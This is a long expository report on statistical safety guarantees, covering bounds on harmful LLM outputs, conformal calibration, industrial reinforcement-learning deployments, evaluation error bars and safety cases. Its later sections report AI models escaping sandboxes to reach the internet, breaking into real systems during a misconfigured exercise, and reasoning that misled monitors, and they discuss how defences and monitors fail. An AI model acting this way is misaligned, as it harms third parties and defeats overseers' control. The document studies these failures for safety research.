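A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a few harmless samples do not show that it never answers harmfully. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The researchers search for likely harmful responses, calculate each one's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and add up the results. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search is.

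In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked how to make an explosive, and each method had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval from zero to about 5% for the probability of one. The search found some and proved a lower bound of about 1 in 2.4 million. That shows that the model is not perfectly safe, but the true probability could still lie anywhere between 1 in 2.4 million and about 5%. The test for harm was also crude, because it only looked for the names of certain chemicals.

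*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method from the University of Illinois, gives an upper bound as well. It repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response and checks each finished one against a fixed rule. Suppose the finished responses that follow the rule have a total probability of 55%, those that break it have 15%, and 30% remains unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 55% and 85%. The researchers call a prompt risky if this probability is below 90%, so this prompt is risky however the remaining 30% turns out.

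To cover more than one prompt, they drew 300 at random from a large collection of requests combined with adversarial instructions, and calculated a confidence interval for the share that was risky. In a test of whether models leaked email addresses, at least 42% of the collection was risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. For toxic text, the certified minimum risky share was 83–90% for three models, but 14% and 26% for the other two.

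On toxicity, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. This comparison understates what sampling can do, because the sampling method also had to give certain bounds. BEAVER's limit of 2,500 steps per prompt is enough to generate about 78 full responses of 32 tokens. If 23 of those were toxic, an ordinary confidence bound would put the toxicity rate above 10%. Sampling also works without the model's token probabilities, which BEAVER needs and a company may hide. Wadhwa and colleagues limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows quickly with length.

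### The arithmetic of rare failures

The 30 clean trials of HC-RLHF gave 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most 9.5%. For n independent tests without a failure, the general formula is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 4,000 tests without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.075%. That is low enough for many purposes, but it would allow up to 75,000 failures in 100 million conversations. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which raises the limit to 0.092%.

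To support a claim that a model fails at most once in a million conversations, a company needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Better mathematics cannot reduce these figures much when the only evidence is a count of failures, because a model that fails once in a million conversations would pass all of 4,000 tests 99.6% of the time. Other evidence can help, and AI laboratories have tried to forecast rare behaviour from smaller samples, but these forecasts need further assumptions.

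For a large laboratory, labelling errors are a bigger obstacle than the cost of labelling. At the crowdworker wage and speed assumed earlier, labelling 3 million answers would cost about $900,000. If people wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, they would raise 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. If they overlooked half of the harmful answers, the true limit would be twice the calculated one.

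### Averages and individual users

A certificate can hold on average while failing a particular group badly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the controlled risk is an average over the whole distribution of test cases. Suppose 90% of harmful messages are in English, and a filter misses 2% of those but half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 6.8%, well within a 10% limit. Jawad and colleagues raise a similar concern that the average pass rate for harmless messages could hide the fact that a guardrail blocks some groups of users far more often than others.

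Calibrating each group separately solves this problem but takes more data. In the earlier example with 99 harmful answers, a threshold could pass with four misses. If the company wanted 95% confidence for 50 topics at once, it would need 99 harmful answers for each topic, or 4,950 in total, and the standard correction would allow only one miss per topic. It would also have to choose the topics in advance. This method can't provide a guarantee for every individual user, because few users supply even one labelled harmful example.

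### Shifting inputs and adaptive attackers

A more general objection is that certificates cover the wrong inputs. The argument has four premises.

A certificate covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration data. This limit follows from the proofs, and Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the model can invalidate their certificate. The error rate may still be acceptable after such a change, but the certificate is no longer evidence of that.

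Conditions do change after release. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one task and used them on another, and the rules exceeded their 5% limit in 18 of 44 task pairs. Calibration can also fail when users' questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed but varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Across eight small models and four data sets, calibration under matching settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under different ones. Companies often change such settings to save money.

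The next step in the argument is that attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would almost certainly get past a guardrail that missed 5% of attacks. Real attempts are not independent, and the outcome depends heavily on the guardrail. Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. One uncertified guardrail had let through 80% of the attacks after 40 variants, while one certified at 10% had let through at most 7% after all 100. But every guardrail faced the same list of variants, so the experiment measured the effect of repeated attempts more than the effect of adapting to the system's responses. With only 30 attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on that 7% is about 20%.

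The last premise is that the worst harm comes from these unusual or hostile inputs. This is plausible for a filter against weapons instructions, where one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm. It is much less plausible for a rule that saves computation on mathematics questions, since few users would gain from making it fail. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat a certificate as proof of security, but it gives little reason to avoid certificates in routine quality control.

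The company can reweight the calibration data to match the new conditions, and *Conformal Risk Control* includes an extension for distribution shift. If programming questions made up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of current use, each would count four times as much, and every other question two thirds as much. That would halve the effective sample size. The company has to know how the mix of questions changed, and reweighting cannot help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration set.

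The company could also keep adjusting the threshold. For a target miss rate of 10%, it could tighten the threshold by nine small steps after every miss and loosen it by one after every success. The steps balance only when 10% of cases are misses, so the long-run rate approaches the target even if conditions change. This requires prompt feedback on every case, but a successful attack may leave no sign. The threshold also tightens only after the damage is done, and failures can cluster even when the long-run average meets the target. Dong and colleagues suggest a less demanding routine, in which the operator regularly audits a labelled sample and recalibrates if the error exceeds the target. In their experiments, recalibrating on the new task brought the error back within the limit for every pair.

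A company can also certify performance on a distribution of attacks, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with adversarial instructions. This answers the objection for attacks that resemble those in the collection, but not for new kinds of attack. Such a certificate is therefore better evidence for delaying a release than for going ahead with it. If 42% of known attacks have a substantial chance of working, the model has a problem whatever new attacks appear, but a low rate on known attacks does not limit how often new ones succeed.

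## How companies deploy learned decision systems

Some companies let learning systems make thousands of real decisions a day, such as which notification to send or how cold to keep a building's cooling water. The best-documented cases use reinforcement learning or bandit algorithms. These algorithms learn which of several options works best and choose it more often. The operators limited the system's actions, ran small live trials and kept an older system that could take over, rather than relying on a proof that the new policy would be safe.

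### Cooling plants

From 2016, a system that Google developed with DeepMind recommended cooling settings for data centres, and human operators applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient action that met its safety constraints.

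Operators set those constraints. The system checked each action against them, and the local controller in the data centre then ran its own check. The system also discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. If it broke a constraint, it switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

Google kept the system that controls cooling in its data centres within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Because the baseline is historical, other changes at the data centres may explain part of the gain.

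A later trial with Trane, which makes building management systems, used a better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months, so both ran under similar weather and demand. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

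The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on later sensor readings. The action limits were guaranteed to hold because the software chose only from actions within them. Enforcing the sensor limits depended on predictions from ten neural networks. The controller rejected an action if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. If prediction errors were normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation, the margin would be wide enough 84% of the time for any one limit. But ten networks trained on the same data can make the same error, and Luo and colleagues wrote that they could not guarantee the sensor limits would be met.

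The researchers also found it very hard to decide how large the penalty for breaking a limit should be, which supports Thomas and colleagues' view that users should state limits instead of penalty weights. Stating the limits was also hard, because the facility managers had never had to write them all down in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the old controller did routinely, and the researchers worked with Trane to relax them.

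Such mistakes were tolerable because the old controller took over whenever the learned one found no permitted action or broke a limit by more than a set amount. A Trane operator then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This fallback resembles returning No Solution Found, except that it can happen at any five-minute step during operation.

The records could not have supported a guarantee in advance. The old controller followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged throughout, so importance sampling would not have worked. Models trained on these records often made predictions that did not depend on the actions. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one. Conditions also changed as sensors drifted and the chillers' performance fell between cleanings. Before deploying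 a new model, the team checked whether its predictions matched a few dozen known relationships, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy.

It is uncertain how widely such controllers are used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work with Trane as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller there may use predictive control, which plans with a model of the plant. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, which they call reinforcement learning. However, their controller looked only 15 minutes ahead, so reinforcement learning and predictive control are close in this case.

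### Notifications and advertising at Meta

Online services can compare policies on far more data. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's platform for reinforcement learning, which the company used to send push notifications and stream video. The platform first scored each new model on logged data with several off-policy estimators, including importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and a method by Thomas and Brunskill. Engineers then gave the model a fraction of live traffic and compared it with the existing system in an A/B test, which assigns users to the two systems at random. After that, the model retrained every day on data it had generated.

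Some research on off-policy evaluation therefore reached a large company, but Gauci and colleagues present the estimates as scores, without a confidence bound or a delta.

The notification trial suggests why a bound would have been of limited use. The new policy initially did about as well as the old one and performed better only as it retrained on its own data. An accurate test on the old logs would have found no improvement to certify, and it could not have covered the later, better policy because that policy did not yet exist.

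Facebook also kept the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's. A PID controller adjusted the policy's threshold so that its mix of actions stayed consistent with the previous system's, according to a passage of the Horizon paper quoted in Interconnects' 2021 commentary *on the Horizon of applied RL*. If the old system sent 30% of possible notifications, for example, the controller could move the threshold until the new one did too. This limits the total number of notifications but not how much any one user's notifications can change.

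*Pearl* (Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer library from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta was integrating it into three products: recommendations, bidding in advertising auctions, and choosing images and text for advertisements. Pearl's safety module can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses, train a policy to avoid variable returns, or keep an average cost below a limit with a Lagrangian method.

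Avoiding variable returns addresses a different risk from the one a statistical guarantee covers. In one of Meta's tests, one action earned 6 on average with a variance of 1, and another earned 10 with a variance of 9. The module being tested scores each action as its average minus β times its variance. With β at 1, the scores are 5 and 1, so the policy picks the first action. More records would tighten a confidence bound but would not change those variances.

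None of the tools in Pearl's safety module tests a policy on held-out data or uses a delta. Of the three products, only the bidding system used the module, which Meta was still testing as a way to stay within advertisers' budgets. Yet in Meta's own comparison of seven libraries, Pearl was the only one with full support for safe learning. A team that wanted a confidence test would probably have had to write its own, whichever of these libraries it used.

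### Adobe's path to confidence sequences

Adobe employed two of the inventors of high-confidence policy improvement, so its later practice helps show whether the idea reached products. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied the confidence bounds to records from two banks' websites in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (2015). One campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other had twelve offers and 4 million interactions. They evaluated new policies using only data from visitors who had received random offers, about 20,000 interactions in the first campaign and 250,000 in the second.

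To collect those records, the banks ran a live experiment on customers, choosing offers regardless of what each person might want. They could instead have tried the new policy on some visitors. A team can reuse random records to evaluate many policies, but evaluating any one policy uses only a small part of them. If a policy always picks one particular offer out of seven, a random choice matches it one time in seven on a single visit and one time in 343 on all three of three visits.

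In 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues) still described recommendation systems that plan for the long term as "in their infancy in the industry". Adobe Research was building such systems to recommend software tutorials, among other uses. The researchers wanted to check the systems with high-confidence evaluation before "costly A/B testing".

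In Adobe's documented products, the guarantee instead applies to the A/B test. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that lets Adobe's customers compare, for example, two versions of an email. An A/B test of a policy needs no importance weights, because the new policy produces its own data. Each user in a group counts once, however many decisions the policy makes about that person.

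An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of users in advance and looks at the result once. Marketers often watch the results come in and stop when a difference looks significant, which makes false alarms more likely. If the error rate is 5% for a single look, it rises to about 19% for ten equally spaced looks. With constant checking, a false alarm becomes almost certain if the test runs long enough.

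### How continuous monitoring works

A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size. With probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true value. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) explains that a company can therefore continue an inconclusive trial without inflating its false positive rate.

A fair betting game explains how an analyst can check an experiment repeatedly and still limit the error rate. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each result of an experiment comparing two versions, at odds that would be fair if the versions were equally good. In that case, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 dollars would come out ahead on average in a fair game. An analyst who declares a difference only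 when the wealth reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one, however often they look.

For normally distributed outcomes, one betting strategy gives the following wealth after n users:

wealth = exp( ρ²S² / (2(nρ² + 1)) ) / √(nρ² + 1)

Here S is the sum of the outcomes' distances from the value under test, in standard deviations, and ρ reflects the size of effect the gambler expects. The confidence sequence contains every value against which the wealth is still below 1/δ. Solving for S and dividing by n gives the formula in Adobe's *Confidence Sequences, p-values, and Confidence* for the average outcome in one group:

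sample average ± standard deviation × √( 2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²) × ln( √(nρ² + 1) / δ ) )

Adobe sets ρ² to 0.001585. For an email that 10% of recipients open, the formula gives these margins at 95% confidence:

| Recipients | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±3.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.59 points | ±0.92 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.19 points | ±0.32 points |

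The confidence sequence is 56–72% wider than the fixed test's interval, so it needs about 2.4 to 3 times as many recipients to match its precision. Maharaj and colleagues likewise found that their method needs two to three times the sample of a well-planned fixed test. The fixed test loses this advantage if the team misjudges the effect. A team that plans for an effect half as large as the real one recruits four times as many users as necessary, and the confidence sequence would usually have finished before then.

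Adobe's guarantee is approximate because clicks and purchases are not normally distributed, and it becomes exact only as samples grow large. In 10,000 simulated tests of two identical versions, Adobe's method kept the error rate below 5%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives methods whose guarantees hold at every sample size. Maharaj and colleagues decided against such methods because they need stronger assumptions and usually produce wider intervals. Thomas and colleagues had made a similar choice when they used the t-test.

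The researchers then analysed 2,089 real tests. The confidence sequence and a repeatedly checked fixed test both found a significant difference in 593 of them, and neither did in 1,185. In 308, or 15%, only the fixed test found one. Maharaj and colleagues treat these as mistakes, but some are probably real differences that the confidence sequence, which is more cautious, had not yet detected.

According to Adobe's *Understand statistical calculations*, the software now labels an experiment conclusive when confidence passes 95% for at least one version, with a correction if there are more than two versions. Adobe's *Create a content experiment* describes an option to send the winner to the whole audience as soon as the software finds it. If the software finds no winner by a set time, the experiment can continue or the software can roll out an alternative. Like a Seldonian algorithm, this process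 has a candidate, a confidence test and a default, but it tests the candidate on real people.

Adobe also offers bandit experiments, which every seven days adjust the share of users who see each version. An older Adobe feature for ranking offers uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method that picks each option in proportion to its chance of being the best. The guarantee is harder to extend to bandit algorithms because they send few users to options that look poor. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) notes that earlier anytime-valid methods exclude nearly all common bandit algorithms, and Maharaj and colleagues left bandits for future work. Adobe's published guarantee therefore covers comparisons between fixed versions but not its bandit algorithms.

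Confidence sequences do not seem to have come from Adobe's 2015 research. None of its three authors is among the ten who described the new service, and the mathematics dates back to work by Herbert Robbins and colleagues in the 1960s. The published papers do not show whether any Adobe product ever ran high-confidence policy evaluation.

### Obstacles in practice

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles, including scarce data from live systems, constraints that a system should rarely or never break, badly specified goals, and having to learn from fixed logs. The lack of a statistical guarantee is not on the list, although high-confidence methods try to address several of the problems that are. The researchers worked at Google and DeepMind, and three of them later joined the cooling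 project, so the list reflects one company's experience more than the whole industry's.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two obstacles. Learners often cannot interact much with the real setting, and the setting can change enough to require a redesign. The survey is about systems that interact with people, such as phone apps that send health prompts, where a poorly timed message may lead someone to delete the app. It recommends repeated cycles in which a team deploys a learner, analyses its data under human oversight, and deploys a revised version.

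Both obstacles also undermine a guarantee computed in advance. A live trial at least measures current conditions, but it too becomes out of date.

### Cheap trials or unaffordable guarantees

For notifications and advertising, companies probably did without prior guarantees because live trials risk little and can be reversed, rather than because they lacked the data to obtain guarantees. Many of Facebook's data sets grew by tens of millions of samples a day, so a shortage of data alone would probably not have ruled out a strict bound. In Adobe's 2015 simulation, a trial on 10,000 visitors would have lost about 765 clicks even if the new policy had earned none, while waiting to collect 2 million trajectories under the old policy would have forgone about 19,000. Logs are still useful for rejecting poor policies, but a rough estimate is enough for that if a live trial follows.

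Live trials can miss slow effects. Theocharous and colleagues imagined one policy that shows visitors a discount immediately and another that leads up to it over several visits. The first gets clicks on 50% of visits but nobody returns, while the second gets clicks on 35% of visits and three times as many clicks per person. A team that compared clicks per visit in a trial would choose the wrong policy, and a confidence sequence would only make them surer of it. Some harm is also hard to reverse. People who receive too many messages may stop reading them, and may not start again after the company withdraws the policy.

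Both explanations fit the cooling plants. The old controller's records could not support a guarantee, and the action limits and the fallback let the operators manage without one. A brief breach of a temperature limit usually does little damage if the old controller can correct it.

In medicine, the difficulty of collecting data is the better explanation. A hospital cannot undo a dangerous dose by switching back to the old policy, and its records are often too few for a useful bound, as the sepsis studies showed. In such settings, an organisation without a guarantee may not deploy the learner at all. The Interconnects commentary predicted that reinforcement learning would stay "on the sidelines" in industry until there were better ways to verify it. That is one person's opinion, and companies rarely publish accounts of systems they decided not to launch. Most of the detailed cases here come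 from companies describing their own successes between 2018 and 2023. These cases probably over-represent settings where trials were easy to run, which makes the need for guarantees look smaller than it was.

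## Statistical evidence in frontier AI laboratories

A laboratory can test a large language model on millions of prompts before release, without importance weights or risk to customers. But the failures it most wants to rule out are rare, and restoring the old model would not undo the harm from some of them, such as help with a biological weapon. Laboratories use statistics to describe their test results, and people decide whether to release the model.

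### Error bars on evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out Anthropic's proposal for reporting test scores with margins of error. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of questions that someone could have asked. For a test of n independent questions marked right or wrong, the 95% interval is approximately:

score ± 1.96 × √( score × (1 − score) / n )

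If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same passage, and the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, the test has only 100 independent results and the margin of error is 5.9 points. Miller therefore recommends calculating the margin of error from groups of related questions.

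An analyst comparing two models should look at the differences question by question. Suppose one model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, another gets 120 wrong, and both miss 61 of the same questions. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Pairing the answers reduces the margin to 1.9 points, because questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise.

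In 2025, Anthropic published a system card, or report on capabilities and safety, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It gives a margin of error for the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmlessly. The formula used to calculate these margins is least reliable for the rare failures that matter most. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%.

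An interval of this kind also relies on the assumptions that the test questions resemble the ones the model will get in use, and that one answer per question is the right thing to measure. Measuring only one answer can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of 1,000 questions correctly on a single try, but when it answers each question ten times, it gets only 85% of them right every time. Sampling error could not explain the gap, since the margin for the single-try score is only 1.1 points. A company that will give a model the same kind of task thousands of times needs to know how often it succeeds every time, which an error bar on the single-try score does not show.

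### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a model gives no harmful answers to 900 test prompts, it could still give anywhere from zero to about 300 harmful answers to 90,000 prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to narrow that range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by using more information from each prompt.

A prompt that produces a refusal every time someone tries it may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for making a poison. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A laboratory can estimate it by sampling many answers or, with much less compute, calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.

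The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. The researchers assume that the rise follows a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

−ln( highest elicitation probability among n prompts ) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then calculate the result for a larger n. The figures in the table are invented. The first two rows represent the laboratory's measurements, and the rest are forecasts.

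| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of a million prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be 63%. The researchers forecast this total risk separately.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the settings in which the researchers forecast the single most effective prompt, however, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a release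 decision, and these occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten values makes the result sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to show how the extremes behave. They also assume that the test prompts and the prompts after release come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. The forecast therefore has no delta. A laboratory can use it to identify a model that is likely to fail at scale despite a clean test record, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

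Developers can also make tests resemble later use by taking them from real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its models from training to release. Before staff can use a new model in their ordinary work, one of the tests replays records from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and measures how the new model behaves, according to a news summary (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). As in off-policy evaluation, once the new model does something the old one did not, the record no longer shows what would have happened next.

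### Release standards and a 35-second limit

None of these estimates leads automatically to a decision. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

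Dangerous capabilities are also defined in words rather than numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At this level, a suitably equipped model can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction, but someone has to judge how many systems count as "many".

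A Seldonian version of the release standard would have to specify an event, a source of prompts, a limit and a delta. For example, it might require 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 attacks from a given collection obtains usable instructions for a weapon. A verbal standard lets the company weigh evidence that can't be counted, such as an expert's opinion of a new type of attack, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a particular release broke the rule.

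OpenAI publishes numbers for some safeguards. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. How much a model can do in that time depends on how many copies are running. At 100 tokens a second, one agent writes 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem, and at the same speed they would write 35 million tokens.

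The limit also applies only if a person or a monitor gives the order. On 20 September 2026, a research model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in its training environment. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay only for breaches that the monitor detects, and the 35-second limit on the response does not indicate how likely a breach is to go unnoticed.

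### Safety cases

Laboratories need some way to combine test scores, forecasts and safeguards into a judgement about a whole model. One candidate is the safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems pose no unacceptable risk.

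A case for continuing a training run might begin with the claim that the model cannot do serious harm outside the laboratory. Three other claims could support it: the model has no route to the internet, monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and staff could stop the model in time. Each needs evidence, such as attempted break-outs by other models, detection rates on staged break-outs, and measurements of how quickly staff can stop a model. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. A statistical guarantee could support one of the claims, for example by putting an upper limit on the share of staged break-outs that the monitor misses, but it could not show that those break-outs include every way a model might escape.

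In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The rules OpenAI described in November require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

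No published safety case for a frontier model appears to state a failure probability. Anthropic came close to publishing a full case in its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, but it described the risk only in words, as very low but not negligible.

Aviation engineers can show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours without flying a billion test hours. They measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. A laboratory could try the same with its layers of defence. If the sandbox, the monitor and the blocking filter each failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But independence is very hard to justify when a capable model is testing the defences, because it can look for a weakness common to all of them. One wrong belief about the situation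 can also defeat several layers at once.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic found an example in 2026. An outside firm, Irregular, had built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic reported three such incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

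The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. This rate is nearly meaningless as an estimate of how the models behave, because it depends so much on how often a test gave a model both open access and a reason to use it. When Anthropic later simulated the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

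More runs would make these percentages more precise, but they would not show how the models act in real surroundings, which the laboratory needs to know. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. A larger sample of the old exercises would have made the estimates more precise but would still have omitted this situation. New monitors that read the model's reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic ran them on it, because the reasoning led them to wrongly classify the environment as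 simulated. Anthropic describes building evaluations that are representative of a system's behaviour in use as an open research problem.

### Whether to aim for a quantitative guarantee

Some researchers see the limits of testing as a reason to build AI systems differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Unlike a test score, it can cover untested situations if the world model describes them correctly.

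Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the researchers behind that proposal, has also worked on a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before the system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics. The guardrail uses data to weight many theories about the world, then estimates an action's risk under a cautious theory that is still plausible given the data.

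Suppose a guardrail assigns a 90% probability to a computer network being simulated and 10% to it being real. An attack would do no harm in a simulation but would have an 80% chance of doing harm on a real network. The average risk is 8%, so a guardrail that allows an average risk of up to 10% would permit the attack. A guardrail that used the more pessimistic theory would put the risk at 80% and block it. Mythos 5 lacked this kind of caution. But the guardrail must consider the true theory and not dismiss it as implausible, as the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning did. If it acts on every remote possibility, it will block nearly everything, like an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found.

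Critics doubt that anyone can supply the models and definitions of harm that such guarantees require. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that we have no models of human bodies or societies detailed enough to prove that an action will not harm them. Harm is also hard to define. A rule against advice that leads to injury would have to deal with correct medical advice that helps most patients but hurts a few. Even in the simulated insulin experiment, where harm was simple to measure, limiting low blood sugar allowed high blood sugar to increase slightly.

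Proponents can answer that a guarantee with stated assumptions is still better than a judgement with unstated ones. They also expect AI to do much of the work of building the models and proofs. This second point has become stronger because the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran together were solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question about fluid flow. Better theorem-proving makes proofs easier to produce, but it does not determine what counts as harm or show what a world model has left out.

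Guarantees look most realistic for containment, because "no data leaves this network" is much easier to define than "no harm". But the proof needs a complete description of the network. The research model that reached a chatbot on 20 September used DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. In July, OpenAI's models had reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software packages. A proof that assumed either service was harmless would have certified a network with a way out. In response to the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

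## Who asks for a guarantee: regulators, customers and the case of differential privacy

Guarantees cost money and reduce performance, so a company has little reason to provide one unless a regulator, a customer or the public wants it. Weak demand might therefore explain why guaranteed safe learning methods are rare in industry as much as technical difficulty does. One way to check is to look at differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that large organisations did adopt. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes.

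### Answering with a coin

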